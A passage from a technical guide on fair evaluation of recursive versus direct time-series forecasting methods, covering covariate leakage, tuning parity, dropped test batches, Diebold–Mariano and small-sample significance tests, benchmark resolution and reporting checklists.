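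Covariates can matter more than the choice between recursive and direct methods. *EnergyBench* (2026), a live test of day-ahead forecasts for European power markets, found that adding covariates cut the pooled error of seven pretrained models by 44% to 51%. For electricity load alone, where daily and weekly cycles already explain most of the movement, the change in error ranged from a 13% reduction to a 4% increase.

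The accuracy of future covariates can also change which model forecasts best. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (2026) tested three models with increasing amounts of noise in the future covariates. After fine-tuning, Chronos-2 was best when the covariates were exact or slightly noisy, but TimesNet, another neural network, overtook it as the noise grew.

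The fix is to use only covariate values available at the forecast origin. *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026) tested how much this matters by running its models with measured temperatures and with weather-model forecasts from the preceding noon. Both versions used the same 208 starting dates, heat-load histories and targets.

If no old forecasts exist, the evaluator can forecast the covariates from each origin and pass those forecasts to the sales model. *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence* (2026) tests this approach. Both methods may use covariates that need no forecast, such as the calendar or prices the company has already set, including their values for the target month.

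### Tuning for different horizons

Fitting a recursive model to one-month errors and a direct model to twelve-month errors is fair, since that difference is a large part of what distinguishes the strategies. The comparison becomes unfair if the company also chooses settings this way, for example by picking the recursive model's lags by their one-month validation error and the direct model's lags by their year-ahead error. Then only the direct model gets settings suited to the year-ahead forecast.

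To treat the methods equally, the evaluator should choose the settings for both with the same score, computed on multi-step forecasts from the same validation origins. For neural networks, this includes choosing when to stop training. Naming the fitting criterion in the results, for example "recursive, fitted to one-month errors", also helps, because the criterion alone can account for the whole gap between the strategies, as it did two steps ahead for the series with coefficients 0.5 and 0.3. If the recursive method's reported validation error is close to its one-month test error and far below its year-ahead test error, the evaluator probably tuned it on one-month-ahead forecasts.

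### Unequal inputs and unequal tuning

A method that uses more lags than the other has an advantage unrelated to whether it is recursive or direct. In the study by Marcellino, Stock and Watson, for example, extra lags accounted for nearly all of a 12-lag direct model's lead over a 4-lag recursive one on price, wage and money series.

Evaluators can either give every method the same length of history or tune the length for each method on the validation window. *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets* (2025) argues for tuning, because the best length differs between models and datasets. Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada (2026), in *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?*, warn that comparing models at a single fixed length can reverse their ranking. *PHAT* (2026) tunes the length for each model and also reports a comparison at equal lengths, so readers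 can see whether the ranking depends on that choice.

A model may not receive the history length given in the settings file. In *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, Sikder and Pillutla (2026) found that 13 of 48 runs had less history than documented at the median test window. The evaluator should log how many past values each method actually used at each origin.

The methods being compared should also get equal tuning effort. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (Saidd, 2026) lists a common flaw in published comparisons: researchers tune their own model but run its rivals on default settings. Saidd gave each of nine networks five tuning trials per task, then froze the settings and trained each network with three random seeds.

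An equal number of trials doesn't guarantee equal tuning, because five may be enough for a model with two settings to tune and far too few for one with ten. Also, if the company tries ten combinations of settings for each of its twelve direct models, it runs 120 trials, compared with ten for the recursive model. A simple remedy is to use the same combination for all twelve direct models. Alternatively, the company can give both methods the same total computing time and report how much each used.

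### Averages over different forecasts

If the company uses forecast origins up to month 119, the extra forecasts at short horizons can determine which method has the lower error. The table shows MAEs for only two horizons.

| | Recursive | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| One month ahead (24 forecasts) | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Twelve months ahead (13 forecasts) | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Average over all 37 forecasts | 2.42 | 2.45 |
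| Average of the two horizons | 2.60 | 2.55 |

The recursive method has the lower error on one average, and the direct method on the other. Both averages are valid, but the company has to decide, before it sees the errors, how much each horizon matters.

Groups of unequal size cause the same trouble elsewhere. *When, Not How Much* (2026) compares models with a simple reference on web traffic, and the reference goes from better to worse, or the reverse, depending on whether each test window or each series counts equally. The paper also gives the exact difference between the two averages. For horizons, it is

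$$\text{pooled average}-\text{equal-weight average}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{number of forecasts},\ \text{error})}{\text{average number of forecasts}} .$$

The difference is zero when every horizon has the same number of forecasts, which is why the company stops at month 108.

Scoring the methods on different origins can bias the comparison, because one method may get the easier dates. For example, suppose both methods would have an average error of 2 at twelve origins and 8 at the thirteenth. If the direct method fails to run at the thirteenth and the evaluator leaves that origin out of its average only, it scores 2.0 against 2.46 for the recursive method and looks 19% better, although the two are equally good. Methods often fail on unusual data, so the missing forecasts tend to be the difficult ones. The evaluator should fill the gap with the forecast the company would use if the method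 failed, such as the seasonal naive forecast.

The number of lags can also change which months a model forecasts. If an evaluator builds the test rows only from months 97 to 120, a model with 12 lags can't forecast before month 109, while a model with one lag starts at month 98. The inputs should include data from before month 97 so that both models forecast the same months.

*Generative Pre-Trained Diffusion Paradigm for Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting* (2024) reports that published studies using different history lengths ended up with test sets of different lengths, and adjusts its own test to match theirs. Counting the forecasts for each method and horizon would reveal any such mismatch.

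### Dropping the last batch

Neural-network software usually processes test windows in groups called *batches*. Some programs drop the last batch if it is not full. This removes the most recent test windows, and the number removed depends on the batch size, which has nothing to do with forecasting.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in their forecasting benchmark, *TFB*, on ETTh2, which contains hourly readings from an electricity transformer. The test period has 2,880 hours, so a 336-hour horizon gives 2,545 windows. The table shows the MSEs of three networks and the number of windows that each batch size leaves out.

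| Test batch size | 1 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows dropped | 0 | 17 | 49 | 113 | 241 | 497 |
| PatchTST | 0.420 | 0.414 | 0.400 | 0.375 | 0.356 | 0.348 |
| DLinear | 0.487 | 0.483 | 0.473 | 0.454 | 0.436 | 0.425 |
| FEDformer | 0.412 | 0.408 | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.383 | 0.374 |

FEDformer has the lowest error when no test windows are dropped, but PatchTST has the lowest at batch sizes of 64 and above. PatchTST's error falls by 17% across the table, even though its forecasts don't change, because the last windows were unusually hard. Calculated from the averages, its MSE on the last 113 windows must have been about 1.4, nearly four times its MSE on the rest.

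Many researchers inherited the fault from the code of Informer, an influential earlier network. When Ait Yahia and colleagues checked sixteen official code repositories in September 2026, six still dropped test windows by default. One of the six predates the first report of the bug. Another, xPatch, keeps the old behaviour to match published results and points users to separate results without it. Forecast errors computed before and after the fix are not comparable, even for the same network on the same data.

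Dropping the last incomplete batch can easily affect a comparison of strategies, because recursive and multi-output networks need different amounts of memory and may run with different batch sizes. If the company processed its 13 origins in batches of eight, it would lose the last five, from month 104 to month 108.

The evaluator should keep the last batch and weight each batch by its size, as *XCTFormer* (2026) does. A plain average of batch errors would give too much weight to the windows in a small last batch. With batches of 32 and a last batch of 17, each of those 17 windows would count almost twice as much as any other. To check the code, the evaluator can rerun the scoring with a different test batch size, which should leave the error unchanged apart from rounding.

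### A paired protocol

In a paired comparison, both methods forecast the same targets from the same origins with the same information. For the company, the steps are:

1. Write down both procedures before running either: the inputs, the estimation window, the fitting criterion, the settings to try and how often to refit. Choose the error measure and the weight of each horizon.
2. Tune both methods on months 73 to 96, using the same multi-step score and the same tuning budget, then fix the settings.
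3. List the 156 forecasts to score, from the 13 origins at months 96 to 108.
4. At each origin, save a copy of the data that ends there, with any covariate forecasts that existed by then. Run both methods on that copy and nothing else.
5. Store the results in one table, with a row for each origin and horizon and columns for the actual value, the recursive forecast, the direct forecast and the seasonal naive forecast.
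6. Check that every horizon has 13 complete rows.
7. In each row, subtract the direct method's error from the recursive method's. Average these loss differences at each horizon, and then over the horizons with the weights from step 1.

Cutting the data at step 4 rules out all the faults caused by seeing later values, as long as the fitting and anything else that learns from the data, such as scaling or choosing predictors, also happen inside that step. Gogas built a dataset with 80 rows and 120 predictors of pure noise for a yes-or-no forecast, scored on a scale where guessing gets 0.50. Choosing the predictors once, on all the training rows, gave a cross-validated score of 0.77, while choosing them again inside each fold gave 0.42.

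Step 6 can also include a check of the one-month-ahead forecasts. At that horizon, a recursive and a direct regression with the same lags are the same model, so their forecasts should be identical. If they aren't, the two programs differ in something other than the strategy. If the company has tuned the lags separately, it can run this check once with equal lags.

The seasonal naive column helps show whether the recursive and direct methods are both poor. Gogas simulated random walks, for which no model can beat using the latest value as the forecast, and trained ten models on each. Reporting the best of the ten on the test set produced a false success in 32% of the datasets. Choosing the model within the training period and testing it formally against a naive benchmark reduced this to between 0% and 1%, but this procedure is also more likely to miss a real improvement.

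Before averaging the loss differences at step 7, the company should plot them by origin. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto recommend looking at errors window by window, because a few windows with sudden changes can dominate an average. The plot would show, for example, whether the direct method's whole advantage comes from two origins just before a strike.

### Comparing procedures or comparing strategies

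To decide which forecasts to use next year, the company should compare whole procedures, with each method using its own best lags and settings and refitted as often as it would be in practice. If the company would refit one recursive model every month but twelve direct models only once a year, the test should do the same, so that the direct method's errors include the effect of its out-of-date coefficients.

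A test can compare refitting schedules. *A unified machine learning approach to time series forecasting* (2020), a study of demand at hospital emergency departments, refitted its models at intervals from one day to 730 days and scored every version on the same 730 days. Qiu and colleagues refit statistical models at every origin but train neural networks only once, because retraining them takes so long. This reflects how people use the models, but a statistical model could win because it was refitted.

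Explaining why one method won requires a different test that changes only the strategy. Green and colleagues, for example, gave both strategies the same small network and the same inputs. But fixed settings may suit one strategy better, as may be true of the published settings that Ma and colleagues kept when they tested block recursion. The company could run both strategies with 4 lags and again with 12 to see whether the result depends on the number of lags.

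Without this control, it is easy to blame the strategy for errors that have another cause. Moreira (2026), in *The Granularity Paradox*, forecast a year of Portuguese public spending on IT services from data at six levels of detail, from annual to daily. On daily data, a year takes 365 steps. The error in the yearly total reached 426% for Holt–Winters, a form of exponential smoothing, while the error for a linear regression stayed between 16% and 17% at every level. Moreira concludes that recursion caused the large error.

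But the two models differ in much more than their strategy. Repeating the latest value, which Moreira also counts as a recursive method, had an error of 26% on monthly data and 24% on daily data, so taking 365 steps did not make it less accurate. A small error in an autoregression's coefficient grows exponentially with the horizon only if the estimated coefficient is above 1, not in general as Moreira argues. With a true coefficient of 0.9 and an estimate of 0.95, the forecast is off by 5% of the latest value after one step, 26% after twelve and practically nothing after 365. Running the same regression on the daily data both recursively and directly would have isolated the effect of recursion.

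## Testing whether a difference is more than noise

The paired protocol gives the company an average loss difference at each horizon. Suppose the recursive method's MAE two months ahead is 0.3 thousand units higher than the direct method's. With only 13 origins, two equally good methods could easily differ by that much.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test for such differences in 1995. It uses only the loss differences, so the forecasts can come from regressions, neural networks or people. The null hypothesis is that the expected loss difference is zero. With *m* forecasts and loss differences *d*₁ to *d*ₘ, the statistic is the average divided by its standard error:

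$$DM=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\omega^2/m}},\qquad \hat\omega^2=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j,\qquad \hat\gamma_j=\frac1m\sum_{t=j+1}^{m}(d_t-\bar d)(d_{t-j}-\bar d).$$

The long-run variance ω̂² adds the autocovariances γ̂ⱼ to the ordinary variance γ̂₀. The sum stops at lag *h* − 1 because the errors of optimal *h*-step forecasts are uncorrelated beyond that. In a long test, the 5% critical value is 1.96.

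Suppose the company's 13 loss differences for forecasts two months ahead (the recursive method's absolute error minus the direct method's) are 0.6, 1.0, 0.8, 0.4, −0.4, −0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 0.3, −0.2 and −0.2. Their average is 0.3, their variance is 0.245 and their autocovariance at lag one is 0.137. The long-run variance is 0.245 + 2 × 0.137 = 0.52, so the statistic is 0.3/√(0.52/13) = 1.50. An evaluator who ignored the overlap would use only the variance, get a statistic of 2.19 and wrongly conclude that the direct method was significantly better.

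Stopping at lag *h* − 1 can leave out real correlation, because many forecasts are far from optimal. *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2020) compares the US Survey of Professional Forecasters' forecasts of the current quarter's unemployment rate with a no-change forecast over 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The standard formula uses no autocovariances at this horizon and gives a test statistic of 2.83, which looks decisive. But the loss differences had a correlation of 0.67 from one quarter to the next, and allowing for several lags reduced the statistic to 1.81. The company would have the same problem if it tested a one-month-ahead model against the seasonal naive forecast, which misses in the same direction for months at a time when sales are growing.

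### The correction for short tests

In a short test, the estimated long-run variance is usually too low, because the autocovariances measure deviations from the sample's own average. The test then rejects too often. In 1997, David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed multiplying the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{m+1-2h+h(h-1)/m}{m}}$$

and comparing the result with a *t* distribution with *m* − 1 degrees of freedom. For 13 forecasts, the 5% critical value is then 2.18 instead of 1.96. The table shows how the correction changes with the horizon.

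| Months ahead | Correction with 13 forecasts | Uncorrected statistic needed to reject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| 12 | 0.11 | 20.0 |

The correction lowers the company's statistic for two-month-ahead forecasts from 1.50 to 1.33. For year-ahead forecasts, the uncorrected statistic would have to reach 20 for the test to reject, which would hardly ever happen with a reasonable variance estimate. A 60-month test window would give 49 year-ahead forecasts and a correction factor of 0.77.

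### When the variance estimate breaks down

The company's year-ahead test has a further problem, because the variance estimate itself is unusable. The deviations from an average always add up to zero, and it follows that the variance plus twice the autocovariances at every lag is also exactly zero. With 13 forecasts at horizon 12, the formula includes every lag except the last. The remainder is

$$\hat\omega^2=-\frac{2}{13}(d_1-\bar d)(d_{13}-\bar d).$$

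The estimate therefore depends only on the average and on the first and last loss differences. If those two lie on the same side of the average, the estimated variance is negative and the statistic does not exist. Otherwise, the corrected statistic simplifies to

$$\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{|d_1-\bar d|\,|d_{13}-\bar d|}} .$$

Suppose the 13 loss differences in the example came from forecasts a year ahead. The next table changes only the last one.

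| Last loss difference | Average | Corrected statistic | Result at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.30 | 0.77 | Not significant |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 3.4 | Significant |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | None | Negative variance |

A rejection here depends on whether the first or last value happens to fall close to the average.

Negative variance estimates are common in less extreme cases too. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated forecast errors with the correlations that overlapping forecasts produce. At six steps ahead, the estimate was negative in about 20% of samples with 16 forecasts and in more than 40% with eight. It was also negative about a third of the time in simulations modelled on a published study of euro-area inflation, with 21 forecasts made twelve steps ahead.

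Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero, which means automatically rejecting equal accuracy in a two-sided test. Harvey and colleagues found that a test with a nominal false positive rate of 10% could then reject nearly half the time when the methods were equally good. Counting every negative estimate as a failure to reject kept the false positive rate at or below about 16%, but made real differences harder to detect.

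### Newer versions for small samples

The standard test treats the estimated variance as if it were exact. Newer versions use variance estimates that cannot be negative, and raise the critical value to allow for the noise in those estimates.

One version, known as *fixed-b*, gives nearby lags more weight than distant ones. Coroneo and Iacone set the number of lags that limits the weighting, *M*, to the whole part of √*m*, which is 3 for 13 forecasts. If *b* is *M*/*m*, the critical value for a two-sided 5% test is

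$$1.96+2.9694\,b+0.416\,b^2-0.5324\,b^3 .$$

For the company, *b* is 0.23 and the critical value is 2.66.

The *fixed-m* version breaks the loss differences down into waves. The slowest completes one cycle over the test window, the next completes two, and so on. If loss differences on neighbouring dates resemble each other, the slow waves are strong, and so the long-run variance is high. The estimate is the average strength of the *K* slowest waves:

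$$\hat\omega^2=\frac{1}{Km}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left|\sum_{t=1}^{m}d_t\,e^{-2\pi i jt/m}\right|^2 .$$

The critical value comes from a *t* distribution with 2*K* degrees of freedom. Coroneo and Iacone set *K* to the cube root of *m*, rounded down. For 13 forecasts, *K* is 2, which gives 4 degrees of freedom and a critical value of 2.78. With a smaller *K*, the test controls false positives better but detects fewer real differences.

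| Test on the company's two-month loss differences | Statistic | Critical value at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the overlap | 2.19 | 1.96 |
| Diebold–Mariano | 1.50 | 1.96 |
| With the Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold correction | 1.33 | 2.18 |
| Fixed-b | 1.71 | 2.66 |
| Fixed-m | 1.27 | 2.78 |

In the simulations by Harvey and colleagues, the fixed-m version had a false positive rate close to the nominal 10% in nearly all multi-step cases and usually detected more real differences than the older test. They recommend the fixed-m version for forecasts more than one step ahead and the corrected Diebold–Mariano test for one-step forecasts, where the corrected test had up to 15 percentage points more power.

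These choices can change a published conclusion. Coroneo and Iacone tested the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters against a no-change forecast, using 44 quarterly rounds. For economic growth one year ahead, the standard statistic was 2.09, significant at the 5% level. The fixed-b and fixed-m statistics were 1.84 and 1.54, neither significant even at 10%. Coroneo, Iacone and Profumo (2024), in *Survey density forecast comparison in small samples*, extended the fixed-b and fixed-m tests to forecasts of a whole probability distribution.

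However, a better test can't add information. The company's 13 year-ahead errors contain about as much information as two independent ones, and Harvey and colleagues simulated only cases with at least 21 forecasts at this horizon. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) had planned to use the Diebold–Mariano test in the real-data part of *Foundation or Formula*. They report dropping it because three rolling origins per series left it without power, even with the small-sample correction.

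### A better model or a better procedure

Diebold later complained, in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, that researchers often use the test to compare models, though he and Mariano had meant it for comparing forecasts. He argues that there are simpler and more convincing ways to choose between models, using the full sample.

The two forecasts in Hansen and Timmermann's example, no change and the average of past changes, show why the difference matters. Suppose monthly changes in sales average 0.1 thousand units, with random shocks of variance 1. The expected squared error is then 1 + 0.1² = 1.010 for the no-change forecast and 1 + 1/*n* for an average over the last *n* months. The average has a larger error than the no-change forecast with 60 months of data (1.017), the same error with 100, and a smaller one with 200. The model with a trend is the true one in all three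 cases, but it forecasts better only with more than 100 months of data.

The usual theory for comparing models concerns the forecasts they would make with the best possible coefficients, those that an unlimited estimation window would give. In 1996, Kenneth West worked out how estimation error affects the test. According to Coroneo and Iacone's summary of his results, the ordinary test remains valid in some cases, such as when the estimation window is much longer than the test window, or when the evaluator uses squared error both to fit and to score the models.

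West's theory does not cover *nested* models, where the larger model contains the smaller one. If the extra predictors are useless, both models give identical forecasts at their true coefficient values. The loss difference and its variance are then zero, so the statistic no longer follows a normal distribution. With limited data, the larger model also forecasts slightly worse on average. Todd Clark and Michael McCracken derived critical values for nested models in 2001.

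Clark and West proposed a simpler adjustment in 2007. If *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the errors of the small and large models and ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ are their forecasts, the adjusted loss difference is

$$e_1^2-\left[e_2^2-(\hat y_1-\hat y_2)^2\right].$$

The added term offsets the noise in the larger model's coefficients. If there were no trend, forecasting with the average change over *n* months would give an expected squared error 1/*n* higher than forecasting no change, and the expected value of the added term would also be 1/*n*. A significantly positive average adjusted difference is evidence that the extra predictors matter, but it does not mean that the larger model currently forecasts better.

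Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, tested the whole forecasting procedure instead, including its estimation window. In their framework the window's length stays limited however long the test runs, so estimation error never disappears. The ordinary Diebold–Mariano statistic then works even for nested models, and Coroneo and Iacone proved that the fixed-b and fixed-m versions do too. In the sales example with *n* = 100, the null hypothesis that the two procedures forecast equally well is true, although the null hypothesis of no trend is false.

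The company is choosing a procedure for next year, so Giacomini and White's approach fits its purpose. Their theory requires a fixed or sliding estimation window. The company's window expands from 96 to 108 months during the test, so it doesn't meet this requirement, but a sliding window of 96 months would.

Recursive and direct methods are also hard to compare when the one-step model is correct, because both approach the same forecast as data accumulates and the loss difference shrinks to zero. An evaluator often can't tell in advance whether two models coincide in this way. *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models* (Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht, 2024) removes the need to check by adding a random perturbation to the numerator and denominator of the Diebold–Mariano statistic.

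Giacomini and White also developed a *conditional* test, which checks whether differences in loss could have been predicted at the forecast origin. The evaluator picks variables known at the origin, such as whether a promotion is under way, multiplies the loss differences by each one, and tests whether all the resulting averages are zero. Two methods can be equally accurate overall while one is reliably better during promotions, in which case the company could switch between them. Only results observed by the origin count as known, so at month 108 the latest year-ahead loss difference available is the one for the forecast made at month 96.

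### All horizons together

The company forecasts at twelve horizons, but at one month ahead a recursive and a direct regression with the same lags are identical, which leaves eleven comparisons. If the company tested each at the 5% level and the results were independent, it would have a 43% chance of finding at least one false difference. The true chance is lower because results at neighbouring horizons are similar, but it is still well above 5%.

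The simplest solution is to run one test. The company averages the loss differences over the horizons at each origin, using the weights it chose in advance, and applies a small-sample test to the 13 averages. Forecast paths from neighbouring origins still overlap by up to eleven months, so the test has to allow for the same correlations as a year-ahead test.

Rogier Quaedvlieg (2021), in *Multi-Horizon Forecast Comparison*, distinguishes two ways one method can be better than another over several horizons. *Average* superiority means having a lower weighted average loss across horizons, so a large gain at twelve months can make up for worse forecasts at two months. *Uniform* superiority means being better at every horizon. To test uniform superiority, Quaedvlieg calculates a statistic at each horizon and uses the smallest, because the method must be better even at its weakest horizon. He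 finds the critical values by resampling blocks of consecutive origins, which preserves the correlation over time and between horizons.

Uniform superiority is a demanding standard, and neither strategy met it in the earlier linear examples because the one with the lower error changed with the horizon. To test for it, the company would also have to leave out the one-month horizon, where the difference is always zero. An average across horizons, weighted by how the company uses the forecasts, is closer to the decision it has to make.

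### More than two methods

Ten candidate methods form 45 pairs, and testing each pair separately would produce many false differences. The *model confidence set*, which Peter Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason (2011) introduced in a paper of that name, handles them all together:

1. Start with every candidate.
2. Test whether all the remaining methods have the same expected loss.
3. If the test rejects, remove the method that performs worst relative to the others, and go back to step 2.
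4. When the test no longer rejects, keep whatever remains.

At the 5% level, the model confidence set contains the best method at least 95% of the time in large samples. The set is larger when the data is less informative, so ten similar methods tested on 24 months would probably all stay in it. Membership therefore shows only that the test couldn't rule a method out as the best, not that the method is good. Unlike White's reality check, the model confidence set doesn't need a benchmark method.

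The evaluator usually finds the critical values by resampling blocks of dates. For year-ahead forecasts, each block should span about a year, and a 24-month window contains only two such blocks that don't overlap. The evaluator must also include in the test every method tried, because searching over methods requires a correction, just as searching over split dates does.

### Pooling many series

A business with thousands of series has many more loss differences than the company has with one, but a test can find false differences if it ignores the correlation between series. If the company forecast 200 products from 13 origins, it would have 2,600 loss differences at each horizon. If different products' loss differences on the same date had a correlation of 0.1, a test that treated all 2,600 as independent would use a standard error about 4.6 times too small and find a false difference about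 two thirds of the time at the nominal 5% level.

The remedy is to average the loss differences over the products at each origin and then run the test on the 13 averages. Averaging over products still makes each value more precise, but the test has only 13 observations, one per origin.

In *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, Islam and Mohammed (2026) show how much pooling series can change the conclusion. They tested methods on 67 months of customer spending at their employer, Field Nation, an online marketplace where businesses hire technicians. The baseline was the firm's existing forecast, last year's value for the same month adjusted for recent growth. Using the same data, period and six-month horizon, they scored the forecasts for both the market total and 1,887 individual customers.

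| | Market total | Individual customers |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the baseline | 2nd of 19 | 23rd of 25 |
| Methods significantly better than the baseline | 0 | 19 |
| Methods significantly worse | 10 | 4 |
| Errors pooled in the Diebold–Mariano test | 126 | 66,068 |

The two evaluations also differed in their methods, origins and error measures. When Islam and Mohammed used the same 19 methods and the same eight origins for both, the baseline ranked 2nd on the total and 17th on individual customers. The ranking changed because swings by individual customers cancel out in the total, leaving a smooth seasonal series that last year's figures forecast well. In a typical month the total moves by 7% of its average level, while the median customer's spending moves by 32%.

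Their results only partly support their conclusion that the number of pooled errors decides whether the test finds a significant difference. With 126 errors, the test still found ten methods significantly worse than the baseline, so it had some power. The main reason no method beat the baseline on the total was that the baseline was nearly the best method there. They repeated the exercise on M5, a public dataset of Walmart sales, with seven simple methods. For store totals, the test had ten times as many errors as for the overall total but still found no method better than the baseline. For individual products in each store, with about 1.4 million errors, it found all six other methods significantly better.

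Pooling also affects which errors count most. LightGBM, a decision-tree method, ranked above the baseline on scaled errors, which make large and small customers comparable. But it was significantly worse than the baseline in the Diebold–Mariano test, which used unscaled errors dominated by large customers.

Islam and Mohammed checked in several ways whether dependence between customers had produced the significant results:

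- They averaged the error differences over all customers in each calendar month and tested the 25 monthly averages. All 19 methods remained significantly better than the baseline.
- They used a single random origin per customer for the Friedman test, which compares the average ranks of all the methods, because one customer's results at different origins are correlated. The smallest significant gap in average rank widened from 0.37 to 0.92, but the order of the methods barely changed.
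- They redrew the list of customers 2,000 times. The baseline came exactly 23rd in 1,992 of the draws and never moved by more than one place.

The monthly averages are the most important check, because a shock in one month affects many customers at once. Resampling customers reuses the same months, so it can't show what would happen in another two-year period.

They also recommend looking at gaps in average rank, arguing that these do not automatically become significant as the number of series grows. But in their own check, the smallest significant gap fell from 0.92 with about a sixth of the data to 0.37 with all of it, which suggests that adding series does make smaller gaps significant. For a large panel, the size of the improvement in units that matter to the business is more useful than either measure.

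### How finely a benchmark can rank

Public benchmarks pool over datasets as well as series to find out which methods will do well on new data. The sampling unit is then the dataset, and benchmarks have few datasets. Sikder and Pillutla calculated the *resolution* of several benchmarks, meaning the smallest true difference between two entries that a 5% test would detect 80% of the time. This is the sample-size formula solved for the difference, with a multiplier of about 3.0 instead of 2.8 because the number of datasets is small.

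GIFT-Eval ranks entries by their average rank over 97 tasks, which come from only 28 datasets. In September 2026 its resolution was 6.8 rank places, while neighbouring entries in the top ten were typically 0.91 places apart. The whole top ten covered 11 places. One of the nine neighbouring pairs differed significantly, but none did after a correction for nine comparisons. Resolving the typical gap would take about 1,340 datasets, 48 times as many as the benchmark has. By 13 November the number of entries had grown from 128 to 170, the resolution had worsened to 17.28 places, and the typical gap had narrowed to 0.48.

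Whether a difference counts as more than noise depends on which data the test treats as independent. Sikder and Pillutla compared the nine neighbouring pairs in the top ten of BOOM, a benchmark of data from computer systems. They found a difference beyond noise in all nine pairs when they treated each of the 2,554 series as independent, but in only five when they grouped the series into 23 subject areas.

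The same issue affects fev-bench, whose confidence intervals come from resampling its 100 tasks. Shchur and colleagues consider one model better than another when the whole interval for its share of wins lies above 50%. But Sikder and Pillutla trace the tasks to 39 families of data. They also simulated GIFT-Eval's layout and found that when tasks from the same dataset were correlated, resampling gave false differences 6% to 10% of the time. This happened even though they required significance both when resampling tasks and when resampling whole datasets. A test that grouped the tasks by dataset had a false-positive rate between 4.4% and 5.8% in all but the most extreme case.

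Another weakness of average ranks is that they depend on which other entries are present. Across four benchmarks, Sikder and Pillutla found 43 cases where two top-ten entries swapped places after an unrelated submission, though neither had been rerun. Averaging each entry's error relative to a fixed baseline prevents such swaps.

Repeating a test over more datasets also can't reveal the effect of a setting that is the same for all of them. To measure one such effect, Sikder and Pillutla cut the history that four pretrained models received to 512 past values, on 70 GIFT-Eval tasks. This raised the error of TimesFM-2.5 and Datadog's Toto by 15.3% each, and that of Moirai 2.0 by 6.2%, compared with using the history length in the benchmark's instructions for each model. Chronos-Bolt's error rose by 2.7%, which could be chance. On the same tasks, the worst entry in the displayed top ten had only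 11.8% higher error than the best. The 95% intervals for the increases in TimesFM-2.5 and Toto start at about 4%, so the data doesn't establish that the effect of history length is larger than that gap.

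## What a fair report contains

A reader can judge a forecast comparison only if the evaluator states the choices behind it. Epidemiologists have agreed on a checklist of such choices, called EPIFORGE. To develop it, Pollett, Johansson and colleagues (2021), in *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, drafted 20 items and asked a panel of disease modellers and forecast users to rate the importance of each. The final checklist has 19 items. Several apply to any holdout test, such as whether the researchers made their forecasts before or after the outcomes, how many models they considered at each stage, and why they chose their forecast horizon. None of the items mentions the number of forecast origins or the refit schedule, which readers of a rolling-origin test also need.

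### The reporting list

| What to report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Dates of the validation and test windows, who fixed them and when | A split chosen after the results can make a useless predictor look significant |
| Length of the test window *P*, stride and number of origins | These determine how much independent evidence the test holds |
| Number of forecasts at each horizon, and any that are missing | Unequal counts change the average, and missing forecasts are often the hard ones |
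| Estimation window and refit schedule | A change of schedule can change which method wins |
| Strategy of each method, and the errors its fitting minimises | "Recursive" covers models fitted to one-step errors and to multi-step errors |
| History length and other inputs each method received | Unequal inputs can cause the whole difference |
| Settings tried for each method, and the score that decided between them | A tuned method has an advantage over one on default settings |
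| A simple benchmark, scored on the same targets | A low error may only mean that the series was easy |
| Error measure, scale, and weights of horizons and series | Each can reorder the methods |
| Every method, dataset and window tried | The best of many attempts is partly lucky |
| For pretrained models, the last date in the training data | The model may have trained on the test period |

*Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* describes its test design in only a few sentences. It gives the test dates (24 June 2024 to 17 June 2025), the 180-day period before them reserved for tuning and early stopping, and the number of forecasts per configuration (54,720). The researchers' code also checks that every configuration covers the same houses, origins and days before computing any score.

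*Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) adds excluded origins and effective sample size to the list. The company's 13 overlapping year-ahead errors carry about as much information as two independent ones, which a reader can't tell from the count alone. The paper also recommends that anyone forecasting real future values save a time-stamped hash of the forecasts before release. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file is edited. The company could do the same with its split dates.

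### Errors by horizon, before any average

The main table should have a row for each horizon, because an average over all horizons can hide that a method is better for the first two months and worse for the next ten. If there are many horizons, the table is easier to read with the horizons combined into a few groups. The electricity study reports results for the next day, days 1 to 7, and days 1 to 30.

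The rows are comparable only if they cover the same origins. *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series* (2026) uses one set of origins for all 14 horizons, so differences in error between horizons can't come from differences in the sample. Its 400-day windows move forward one day at a time, so neighbouring windows overlap by 399 days. The paper therefore uses the share of windows with a positive result to describe how long an effect lasted, and does not count those windows as independent successes.

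A fair report gives an interval for each difference between methods. Shchur and colleagues give intervals only for pairs of models, because separate intervals don't account for the correlation between the models.

### How the split changes MASE

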